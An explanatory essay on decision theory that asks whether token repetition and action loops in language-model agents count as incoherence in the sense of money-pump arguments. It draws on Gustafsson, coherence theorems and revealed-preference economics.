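# Do low-level behavioral loops count as incoherence in money-pump arguments?

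## Money pumps and the kinds of loop at issue

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a money-pump argument tries to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational. It does so by describing a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. The usual target is a preference cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) may also get stuck in a loop, printing the same sentence over and over, and an agent that runs on such a model may repeat a command that has already failed. This repetition wastes time and money, much as the trades in a money pump do, but nothing in it looks like a preference for one thing over another. The question is whether such loops are incoherence in the sense the money-pump argument needs, or only malfunctions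 that resemble it.

### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets the example in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). Two other contracts lie on the dean's desk: an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because an extra $500 doesn't make up for one step down in rank. But the candidate prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 makes up for two steps.

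The dean knows this and hints at a bribe. The candidate pays $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. Each swap brings a contract the candidate prefers to the one in hand, even after paying. The candidate ends up back with the full professorship, $60 poorer, and the dean is hinting at contract C again.

The pump requires strict preferences. Someone strictly prefers X to Y if they rank X at least as high as Y and do not rank Y at least as high as X; if they rank each at least as high as the other, they are indifferent. Gustafsson assumes that a person with a strict preference would always give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get X rather than Y. The dean collects that amount. A candidate who was indifferent among the contracts might keep swapping them, but would have no reason to pay to do so.

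What the candidate ends up with is dominated: worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Contract A minus $60 is contract A with less money, and the candidate could have had the whole of contract A by walking out. Gustafsson's main premise is that it is irrational to pay *knowingly* for what one could have kept for free, which sets aside ordinary swindles, where the victim knows less than the swindler. (A candidate who saw the whole series coming would stop after the first swap, but Gustafsson also builds pumps that catch people who look ahead.)

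The dean is an exploiter, a party that gains from an agent's repeated losses and can arrange for them to continue. The loss does not require bad intentions. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014), Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. He pays a vendor a little to exchange a pint of vanilla for strawberry, then trades the strawberry for chocolate and the chocolate for vanilla at no charge. Dougherty then replaces the scheming vendor with a kindly old man who only wants people to have the flavour they want, and who takes a token fee. Jones still ends up with the original vanilla and less money, "better off in no respect".

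### Preferences, policies and states

The dean learned the candidate's preferences from an informant, but a machine's preferences usually have to be inferred from its behaviour. A revealed preference is one that an observer ascribes to an agent based only on what it chooses when alternatives are available. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), an economist's proposal for testing language models, gives the standard version for a shopper. If the shopper buys a bundle of goods x at prices p, the purchase directly reveals a preference for x over another bundle y if y cost no more than x at those prices, or p · y ≤ p · x. For example, if apples cost $10 and pears $9, buying the apples counts as preferring them. But if the pears cost $12 and the shopper had only $10, buying the apples reveals nothing about the pears. This condition is easy to apply in a shop, but it is much less clear what alternatives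 a model had when it printed a sentence for the fortieth time.

Philosophers often mean more by "preference" than a pattern in someone's choices. For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank the options a certain way in one's mind if one were to compare them, and the ranking has to be psychologically real. Revealed preferences don't require such a ranking, so an observer can ascribe them to anything that chooses.

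Two further terms come from the mathematics of decisions over time. A state is whatever a description of the system and its surroundings treats as one situation. A policy is the rule that fixes what the system does in each state it can be in. A thermostat's policy fits on one line: heat when the room is below 20 degrees, otherwise do nothing. In the simplest setting, which the 2024 essay *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses, the current state and the current action completely determine the next state. If the policy also looks at nothing except the current state, then a system that once returns to an earlier state will go round the same circle forever. (The essay lets the policy take account of the time as well, and a system with a clock can break out.)

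This mathematics does not determine how finely to divide situations into states. A room that is at 18 degrees on both Monday and Tuesday has been in the same state twice if the description records only temperature, but in two different states if it also records the date.

### How a language model writes and how an agent acts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or word fragment. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token; the software around it picks one and adds it to the end. The lengthened text then goes back in, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write a step as

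Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model (with the random pick folded in) and ⊕ means "append". They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. Anything that person knows about the work so far has to come off the board.

The agent at issue here is a language model that can use tools to search, run commands and edit files. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives a request and outputs a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. In the guide's example, the request is to fix failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets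 three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports that they pass. A developer can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but there is no default limit on either.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts this cycle into a formula much like the one for tokens:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ).

The context Cₜ is everything the model has in front of it at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ is the observation it gets back. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action given the context, so the same context can lead to different actions on different occasions. Engineers call the ordinary cycle of action and observation "the agent loop", which invites confusion because an agent that is working properly may repeat this cycle dozens of times on one task. The loops at issue are failures within this cycle.

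### Four cases

| Case | What it does | What recurs | What is lost | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repeater | Prints one sentence until it hits a length limit | A stretch of text | Tokens, and often the answer | Whoever pays for the text or is waiting for it |
| The retrier | Reruns a failed search | An action and its result | Rounds, tokens and tool use | The operator, who also gets less done |
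| The reverser | Changes a file, changes it back and starts again | A sequence of actions, and the contents of the file | The same, plus the work it undoes | The operator |
| The cycler | In separate prompts, picks A over B, B over C and C over A | Nothing visible | Nothing, until someone turns the choices into trades | Whoever's money the model is spending |

The repeater is in a token-level loop, in which a language model produces the same stretch of text over and over. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), which tests a way of suppressing such loops, describes runs of dozens or hundreds of repeated tokens. These runs sustain themselves because every repetition goes back into the input. Some runs are far longer. *ExpConCAD* (2026) presents a system that turns written descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs. When the system used the language model Qwen3.5-27B,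 8.5% of samples in one configuration and 10% in another repeated until they filled the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. No samples did this when the system used GPT-5. The long repeats considerably increased average token use, and the person running the system pays for tokens even if they contain no design.

The retrier repeats actions rather than text. In an action-level loop, an agent repeats an action that changes nothing, or keeps making and undoing the same change. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, with one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times without marking the server it found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The search had not crashed, but it could not return anything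 new until the agent marked that server. In the loops Gumaan studied, the call does return an error, and small models become more likely to write the same call again after the error is recorded.

Chen and colleagues count a step as looping if the agent has already made the same call, with the same arguments, and received the same observation. A repeated call that returns something new does not count. The rule is easy to check by machine, but it does not depend on why the agent repeated itself. This produces odd edge cases, such as counting an agent as looping when it sensibly checks twice whether a download has finished and gets "not yet" both times.

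They also measured the waste from looping on CodeGym, a set of tool-using tasks, with the model Qwen3-8B working from a shortened record of its own history. Runs with at least one loop contained 6.5 looping actions on average. These runs took 10.5 more actions than loop-free runs and produced about 11,000 more tokens. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks, which would make a run longer whether or not it looped. But the looping actions gave the agent nothing it did not already have, and when rounds are capped, each one uses up a chance to do something useful.

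The reverser does change things. Say an agent raises a time limit in a settings file from 30 to 60 seconds so that one test will pass. Another test now fails, so the agent puts the limit back to 30. The original failure returns, and the agent raises the limit again. This loop looks most like the dean's office, since the file returns to its old contents as contract A returned to the candidate, with a charge for every step. Chen and colleagues' rule would miss the first cycle, because raising the limit and lowering it are different calls, and would catch the agent only when it raised the limit a second time.

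The most similar documented behavior is in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), in which an agent running on a language model tries to open a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. The paper defines an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in one trial. The agent did eventually break out of its loops, but often after using so many of its permitted moves that it ran out before solving the puzzle. A recurring sequence need not undo anything, so not all of these loops are cases of the reverser, though the agent's operator bears the same kind of loss.

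In the cycler's case, someone asks a model to choose between A and B, and it picks A. In separate fresh prompts, with no record of its earlier answers, it picks B over C and C over A. Nothing visibly repeats, but together these answers are a decision-level inconsistency, which means a set of choices that no single ranking of the options fits, whether or not there is visible repetition. It matters that the three answers come from what one could call a single chooser. Andrews suggests keeping the model in one fixed role throughout such a test (a weather forecaster, say), because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

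The cycler has not yet lost anything by giving three inconsistent answers instead of three consistent ones. It loses only if somebody offers it the choices in sequence and charges a fee for each, as the dean did. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who found that such sequences of trades can exploit intransitive preference orderings in language models. Whoever had given the model money to spend would bear the loss. In the dean's office, the person with the preferences also makes the choices and loses the $60. With these four systems, it is not obvious that anything has preferences, and someone else loses the money.

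### Three views

People who agree about everything that happens in the four cases can still disagree about which cases are incoherent. On one view, a loop is incoherent if it wastes something the system could have kept, whatever causes the loop. On another, only preferences can be incoherent, so a loop counts only if a preference cycle causes it. On the third view, the answer depends on how we describe the states, so the same behaviour can be incoherent under a coarse description and coherent under a finer one.

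## The view that a wasteful loop is incoherent whatever causes it

People who hold this view start with the candidate who ends up with contract A minus $60. That is worse than contract A, and anyone can see this without knowing what the candidate was thinking. The agent that keeps raising and lowering a time limit seems to fail in the same way, since the operator pays for edits that leave the file as it was. If the loss makes the candidate irrational, it is hard to see why a different cause should excuse the agent.

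### Losses without a trader

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives several cases in which nobody sets out to profit. In one, borrowed from Steve Omohundro, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. In another, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with, so her strategy is dominated as long as apples are worth anything to her.

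In a third case, there is no trading partner to gain from the agent's loss. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he is willing to pay $1 million for one life but not about $33,000 for another, and he could save more people with the same money. Yudkowsky's general claim is that either some consistent price per life fits Robert's decisions, or rearranging the budget would save more lives. He allows for exceptions when an option costs more than what remains of the budget. The claim is only about Robert's outward behaviour, so Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind.

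The essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes what such results establish, but it too treats exploitation as the special case of a dominated strategy in which someone else gains from the agent's loss. On this usage, the dean makes the candidate's loss easier to see, but it would still be a loss if no one gained from it.

### The 2024 theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which johnswentworth posted in August 2024, uses no trades. As in the simple setting described earlier, the current state and action determine the next state, and the policy can depend on the time as well as the state. Value depends only on the state at the final time T.

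Every policy is optimal for an empty goal, which assigns the same value to every final state. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal *only* for that goal, and it identifies them.

The proof works backwards from the end. Write V(S, t) for the best final value that one can still reach from state S at time t. At time T this is just the value of S itself. Before then,

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

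where the maximum runs over every state S′ within one step of S. A policy is optimal exactly when it always steps to a state with the highest V on offer.

Suppose that two different states at time t − 1 both give access to A and B, and that the policy goes to A from one state and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and the second requires V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two values are equal. In the essay's terminology, such a pair of choices is an inconsistent revealed preference.

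From A at time t the policy ends in some final state X, and from B at time t it ends in some final state Y. An optimal policy gets the best value available, so X is worth V(A, t) and Y is worth V(B, t). Since these values are equal, X and Y are worth the same. Another inconsistency may make Y worth the same as a third final state Z, and then X and Z are worth the same too. If all the final states are connected this way, the empty goal, which values them all equally, is the only one left.

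The converse also holds. Suppose the links leave the final states in two or more separate groups. The policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would be another inconsistency and would have merged the groups. So we can number the groups in an order that agrees with every choice, and the policy is optimal when those numbers are used as values.

The essay concludes from this that coherence concerns revealed preferences, even in a system that also has other kinds of preferences. It also concludes that coherence does not depend on adversaries, which answers people who say that nobody will try to money-pump them and that they would notice if someone did.

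### Two places and a tank of fuel

Suppose a system can be in only two places, A and B. At each of ten steps it can stay or move to the other place, and it always moves. It chooses B over A when it is at A, and A over B when it is at B. So A and B must be equally valuable at every step, including the last, and the policy serves no goal that distinguishes between them.

Now suppose each move burns a litre of fuel and any fuel left at the end is worth something. A system that starts at A with ten litres and keeps moving finishes at A with none, whereas it would have finished there with all ten if it had stayed put. Staying therefore dominates moving, and we can show this without knowing the system's preferences.

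This is about as good a case as the view can have, but the theorem provides only the first half of it. Once fuel counts, a final state has to include the fuel level as well as the place, and the moving system's choices are no longer contradictory. From "A with five litres" it can get to "A with five" or "B with four", and no other starting point has the same two options. The policy is now perfect for the goal of finishing with as little fuel as possible. We rule that goal out because we have assumed that fuel is worth having.

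The first half also has a limit, because the theorem's own example of incoherence is a policy that never moves, in a world where every state can be reached from every other. With two places, such a policy picks A over B when it starts at A, and B over A when it starts at B. This is the same contradiction as before, and it again forces A and B to be equal. The table compares four policies, and its third column ignores the value of fuel.

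| Policy | Ten steps from A | Goals it can serve | Litres burned from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | Back and forth, ending at A | None that tells A from B | 10 |
| Always stay | At A throughout | None that tells A from B | 0 |
| Head for A | At A throughout | Finishing at A | 0 |
| Always move for nine steps, then head for A | Back and forth, ending at A | Finishing at A | 10 |

The theorem's test detects a failure to steer towards any final state, and looping is only one way to fail. The second policy fails the test without burning any fuel, and the fourth passes it after burning the whole tank.

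The first and fourth policies also behave identically when they start at A. They differ only when they start at B, where the first ends at B and the fourth ends at A. An observer therefore can't tell from the log of a single run from A which of the two produced it. To find an inconsistent revealed preference, the observer has to know what the system would have done from a different starting point.

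Some of the theorem's simplifications are harmless. If a policy is only approximately optimal, inconsistent choices between A and B show that their values are close, though perhaps not exactly equal. Chance in what happens next is also easy to add. But *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concedes that uncertainty about the *current* state "completely destroys the proof", and software agents often have this kind of uncertainty. For example, an agent that reruns a search may not know that the result will be the same. The restriction to final states is also essential. If every step can carry its own reward, any policy is optimal under some set of rewards, so one could object that the looper may value the whole path. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (johnswentworth, 2024), published four months earlier by the same writer, notes that even a rock's behaviour is consistent with maximising some short-term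 utility.

### Reflexes, makers and rivals

The theorem applies to any rule for acting, but it gives no reason to expect loops to harm a system. Udell offers one in *Agency and Coherence*, using creatures that have no preferences. Udell imagines a population of replicators, things that copy themselves, each with a random set of reflexes. A reflex turns one local situation into another with some probability. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others reach a situation by a less reliable route than one they could have taken. A few have reflexes that never double back, and these replicators reach any given situation more often. If reaching that situation helps a replicator copy itself, these reflexes spread.

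In an environment of "dumb matter", a cyclic reflex harms its owner only when the wrong situation happens to arise, but coherent replicators can create that situation on purpose to exploit incoherent ones. Udell thinks most machine-learning systems face only the weaker pressure of the first environment, since they train alone on data and not against opponents. The argument is a thought experiment, which Udell labels "spitballing", but it supports the view by applying "incoherent" to a set of reflexes and giving a reason to care about the label.

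A reader's comment on the essay questions how strong the pressure is. Suppose a coherent agent takes 1 unit of time per step, and a sloppier one takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. The commenter calculates that the sloppier agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps. The number makes sense if any mistake loses the race, because the chance of making no mistakes is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%, over 68 steps and just below half over 69. So selection may leave an occasional loop in place if the machinery that prevents loops is slow or uses a lot of resources. The commenter grants that this calculation no longer applies once a coherent rival is around to exploit the mistakes.

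Some real animals have cyclic reflexes. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports experiments in which roundworms chose between pairs of smells. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers traced the cycle to effects inside single sensory neurons, a much simpler process than deliberating about contracts. It did not come from pooling worms that each had a different but consistent order. However, the researchers had to adjust the doses to find a combination that reliably produced the full cycle. Worms in the soil may seldom meet that combination, so selection may have had little chance to remove the cycle.

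Relying on natural selection raises a deeper difficulty. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025), a study of decision biases, argues that choices which look irrational by economists' standards can improve an animal's fitness. If so, selection works against incoherence only where incoherence lowers fitness.

People who build and sell machines exert more direct pressure. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways coherence arguments could affect a system: it may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace's example is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evenings alone, when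 the original $5 membership had no such restriction. The assistant may have a reason to change if it has its own preferences about money, but the user and the maker have a reason to change it either way.

Grace does not hold the view that a wasteful loop is incoherent whatever causes it. On Grace's account, coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system really has, and coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. But Grace thinks a mismatch between such a system's behaviour and its makers' preferences would probably produce an "analogous force", and that competition would produce a similar one. In one of Grace's footnotes, an owner won't pay $13 for a red ball, but the owner's AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may consistently value red balls differently on Tuesdays, but the owner and the AI together could have done better.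 The retrier and its operator are in a similar position, since the operator would not have paid for the third identical search. This explains well why engineers try to get rid of loops, but it means that the incoherence, if that is the right word, belongs to the machine and its operator together rather than to the machine alone.

### A measure taken from receipts

Economists can measure inconsistent choices in dollars without asking about motives. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, begin with a shopper who buys two goods, say apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, the shopper buys one apple and two pears. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys two apples and one pear. Each time, the shopper spends $5 when the other basket would have cost $4. A trader who knows the shopper's plans can buy each basket when it costs $4 and sell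 it to the shopper when it costs $5, making $1 each time.

The money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, expresses the trader's gain as a share of what the shopper spends. For a cycle of baskets x₁, x₂ and so on, bought at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first again. For the apples and pears this comes to $2 out of $10, or 20%. The formula needs only prices and purchases. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether such traders would drive inconsistent shoppers out of a real market.

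*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* calculated the index for 494 American households, using two years of supermarket food purchases grouped into 26 four-week periods. At some point, 396 of the households made choices that didn't fit any consistent ranking of baskets. The typical index was about 6% of spending, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the price records, mainly from unrecorded coupons, could have accounted for all of it. The paper covered only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues later showed, in a comment on the paper, that averaging the index over all of a household's violations is computationally hard on large datasets.

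Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader could extract from the shopper equals the least waste we can attribute to the shopper, whatever the shopper's tastes. Waste here means the enjoyment, net of money spent, that the shopper missed. On each date the shopper could have bought one of the baskets from another date. Reshuffling the baskets among the dates changes the bill but not the total enjoyment, because the baskets are the same. The best reshuffle saves exactly the trader's largest profit, so the waste can never be smaller than that profit. The harder part of the proof shows that the two are equal for some tastes.

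They also describe a shopper who has one fixed set of tastes and still loses money in this way, because the shopper responds to prices that are out of date. Say that prices keep a fraction α of last period's departure from their average, plus some random change, and that the shopper's information is k periods old. The average waste is then

(1 − αᵏ) × S,

where S is the most that anyone could save by timing the same purchases well, compared with ignoring prices altogether. If α is one half, information that is one period old loses half of S, and information that is two periods old loses three quarters. This shopper has no preference cycle. The retrier, which never marked the server it found, had a somewhat similar problem with an out-of-date record. Whether anyone could actually profit from a system like that is a further question, but the formula does show that a pattern of losses can look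 just like the result of confused preferences and come from somewhere else.

The index detects loops poorly, though. A shopper who buys the same basket every week, regardless of prices, scores zero because every difference between baskets is zero. Echenique and colleagues also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random. Only three or four households in 494 violated the consistency conditions, which makes random shoppers look much more rational than the real ones by that standard.

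### Incoherent or only wasteful

None of these arguments requires the looping system to have preferences, but each relies on the outcome mattering to somebody or something. Alice has to value apples, and leftover fuel has to be worth having. Udell's replicators do better or worse at making copies, Grace's owner dislikes overpaying, and the economists' shopper would rather pay less. In a favourable review of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader assumes only that an agent will try not to shoot itself in the foot "by its own lights", and adds that what counts as doing so depends on what its goals are about. The repeater and the retrier may have no goals of their own, and the money they waste belongs to the operator.

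That makes it hard to say what "incoherent" adds to "wasteful". A dripping tap wastes water, and its owner has good reason to fix it, but nobody calls the tap incoherent. A supporter of the view can answer that a tap doesn't do different things in different situations, so there is nothing for it to be inconsistent about. A badly designed thermostat, by contrast, might heat a room to 22 degrees, cool it to 18, and start again, although it could leave the temperature alone at any point. No ranking of final temperatures makes sense of this behaviour, so the thermostat has a fault besides waste, and it would still have that fault if electricity were free.

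A commenter on the theorem asks whether it assumes an agent that is trying to maximise something over outcomes. Strictly, it doesn't, because the proof covers any rule for acting, including a broken thermostat's. But saying that something serves no goal is a criticism only if somebody meant it to serve one.

The reverser is in the thermostat's position. When the limit is 30 seconds it chooses 60, and when the limit is 60 it chooses 30, with both settings available each time. If only the final setting matters, this is exactly the two-place system, and it is fair to call the reverser incoherent even if every edit is free. The retrier's search, by contrast, changes nothing, so if we look only at the grid, the retrier stays where it is. By the theorem's standard, staying put is a contradiction only if the system would also have stayed put in other states, when it could have moved between them.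 A system also stays put once it has reached the state it was heading for, and three identical searches don't show which kind of system the retrier is. To fault it on that evidence, we have to count the operator's bill, which shows only that the retrier is wasteful.

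## The view that only preferences can be incoherent

As philosophers such as Gustafsson interpret money-pump arguments, the candidate who leaves $60 poorer is irrational because of how the candidate ranks the three contracts, and the loss only reveals this. The retrier also costs somebody money, but if it ranks nothing, it has nothing that could be incoherent. Even a system with preferences is open to this particular charge only if those preferences form a cycle.

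### A pump that takes payment first

For candidates who can see the dean's offers coming, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* has the Upfront Money Pump, in which the victim pays at the first step or not at all. In the dean's office, it would go as follows. The candidate holds contract A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. Keep A, but pay $20.
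2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

A candidate who turns down all three offers keeps A and pays nothing, so the first offer looks absurd. But a candidate with foresight will work out what would happen after a refusal by reasoning backward from the last offer.

At the third offer, the candidate would choose C over A, because they prefer it. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since the candidate prefers B to C, they would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. The candidate prefers A minus $20 to B, and so pays the dean $20 for a contract that was free.

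Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle. The table works through the same three offers for each case.

| Preferences | At the third offer | At the second offer | At the first offer | Leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | Would take C | Would take B | Pays | A minus $20 |
| The same, but A over C | Would keep A | Would refuse | Refuses | A |
| The same, but C over B | Would take C | Would refuse | Refuses | C |
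| The same, but B over A | Would take C | Would take B | Refuses | B |

The dean, the offers and the candidate's foresight are the same in every row. Without the cycle, the candidate gets their favourite contract and keeps the $20.

Reasoning backwards like this can be a problem, because it may require people to trust their future judgement even after they have made a mistake. Gustafsson designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid that. He assumes only that the candidate stays rational, and expects to, at points that they can reach without a mistake. Suppose the candidate could reach all three offers without a mistake. They would take C at the third, so refusing B at the second would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose they could reach the first two without a mistake. They would accept B, because refusing it would be a mistake. But they like B less than A minus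 $20, so refusing the first offer would also have been a mistake. The only choice that isn't a mistake is to pay at once.

If adding the same small sum of money to every option preserves the cycle, Gustafsson can extend the series until the candidate pays more than $1,000,000.

One objection is that paying the $20 was sensible. At the first offer, the candidate can't secure A for free, because they would go on to accept B. Gustafsson agrees that the choice seems rational given the preferences, but replies that the target is "the structure of your preferences". The candidate can't rely on their later choices because their preferences are cyclic. (Someone who could make a plan and stick to it regardless would escape, but Gustafsson argues separately that this solution has its own problems.) The criticism therefore applies to the preferences rather than to any single step, so it doesn't apply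 to a system whose steps don't come from a ranking at all.

### The loss as a symptom

The philosopher Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes vulnerability to exploitation as "indicative, not constitutive" of the defect in cyclic preferences. The phrase comes from Levy's account of a 2013 argument by Gustafsson that involves no trader. In it, the candidate has to choose one of the three contracts in a single decision, and whichever one they choose, they prefer another. Their preferences can't settle the choice even though nobody charges a fee.

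Levy quotes David Lewis making a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Lewis remarks that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to deal with those there are. Lewis thinks people who are open to such bets are irrational because they hold two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, even if this never costs them any money.

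Levy also argues that the money pump fails, with or without a trader. Someone's preferences between each pair of contracts need not determine what they prefer when all three are on offer. They might pick at random, or consider the three afresh, and be content with the result. If this is right, the cycler's three answers don't show what it would choose if offered all three options at once. But the distinction between the defect and its symptoms doesn't depend on whether the pump succeeds.

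A loop's losses are a sign of incoherence only if a preference cycle produces them. For the retrier's wasted searches to be such a sign, it would have to prefer, say, searching to marking the server, marking to stopping, and stopping to searching. Three identical searches are no evidence of that. The repeater is an even weaker candidate. At each step it gives a high probability to the next word of the same sentence, but a high probability is not yet a preference, any more than a loaded die prefers to land on six.

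The reverser is harder to classify. It chose 60 over 30 and then 30 over 60, which was enough to make it incoherent under the toy coherence theorem if only the final setting mattered. But each edit fixed whichever test was failing at the time. The agent may want both tests to pass and not have realized that neither setting achieves this. In that case its preferences are coherent, and the problem is its understanding of the situation.

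On this view, therefore, whether a system is incoherent doesn't depend on how much it loses. An agent that reruns a failed search until it has used up its whole budget may be coherent, or may not be the kind of thing that can be coherent at all. An agent with cyclic preferences may be incoherent even if nobody ever trades with it and it loses nothing.

### What counts as having a preference

This view assumes that we can tell whether a system has preferences, but economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a preference is. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) sets out the two main positions. Behaviourists hold that "preference" just describes patterns in what people choose. Mentalists hold that preferences are real states that help to produce those choices and that, like electrons, can't be observed directly.

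Dietrich and List also distinguish the claim that choices are the only evidence economists may use from the claim that preferences are nothing over and above choices. Both claims are called revealed preference, but someone can accept the first and reject the second, because the only evidence for something need not be all there is to it.

If the behaviourists are right, this view comes close to the view that any wasteful loop is incoherent. The reverser's edits would be its preferences, whatever lay behind them, provided both settings were available each time. So those who think only preferences can be incoherent have good reason to side with the mentalists.

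Dietrich and List base their case for mentalism on ordinary scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them. The best theories of how people decide need something that ranks options and motivates choices, so economists should accept that it exists too, unless they have a separate reason to doubt those theories. A state counts as a preference at least partly because it plays this motivating role. The argument doesn't require neurons, so a machine could have preferences. But by the same standard, we should credit a machine with preferences only if the best explanation of its behaviour needs them. The best explanation of why a model printed one sentence forty times may not need them.

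Choices alone often can't show whether someone's preferences are incoherent. Dietrich and List discuss an example from Amartya Sen's 1993 paper *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, yet the guest isn't confused. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company. All three explanations fit both choices, but they predict different answers if someone asks the guest and different behaviour at other dinners. Dietrich and List conclude that researchers should use both kinds of evidence.

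Critics of revealed preference point out that you can't read preferences off choices without knowing what the chooser believed. In one of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, and anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists do need a "limited mentalism" about the options, but that preference can still be a pattern of choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two conditions this limited mentalism involves. The description of an option has to fit what the agent believes about it, and it has to include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present or absent.

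The first condition helps the retrier. If its third search was, as far as it had registered, a way to find a new server, then it made the same choice three times, "look for the next server", and its choices don't form a cycle.

Beck objects to the second condition. If a feature changes someone's choice, the obvious explanation is that their preferences respond to it, so the condition still relies on the information about motives that Thoma wanted to do without. Beck prefers to treat a preference as whatever mechanism plays the right role in producing choices. The same disagreement arises in another of Thoma's papers, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), which disputes the common belief that decision theory is a tidied-up version of everyday talk about beliefs and desires. In the paper's example, someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and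 tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Thoma doubts that she ever formed an attitude as detailed as "coffee on days without meetings", although decision theory needs one to make her choices consistent. Beck replies that the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on some days and tea on others can count as her preference, even if she is conscious of only part of it.

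The example also shows that a short record of behavior can mislead. Someone who watched her only on days without meetings would conclude that she always prefers coffee, which would fit everything they had seen but be wrong about the mechanism.

The same dispute arose over machines when Grace argued that a system's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit and talk, while the other are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but only the second couple have a conflict, and their car will probably drive off once they resolve it.

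Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, agrees that it is hard to define preferences without mentioning behaviour, and sees this as the problem with Grace's position. In a footnote, Grace counts something as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this definition is behavioural, so "you still have to extract preferences from behavior". Ngo compares expected utility, the average score that a fully coherent agent is supposed to maximise, to health points in video games, where characters die when their points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to real health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but they would not help anyone design an artificial liver.

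Rohin Shah, another commenter, places the gap earlier in the argument, at the assumption that an agent cares about something. Coherence arguments work well enough given that assumption, but they can't show that it's true. In 2021, Shah questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

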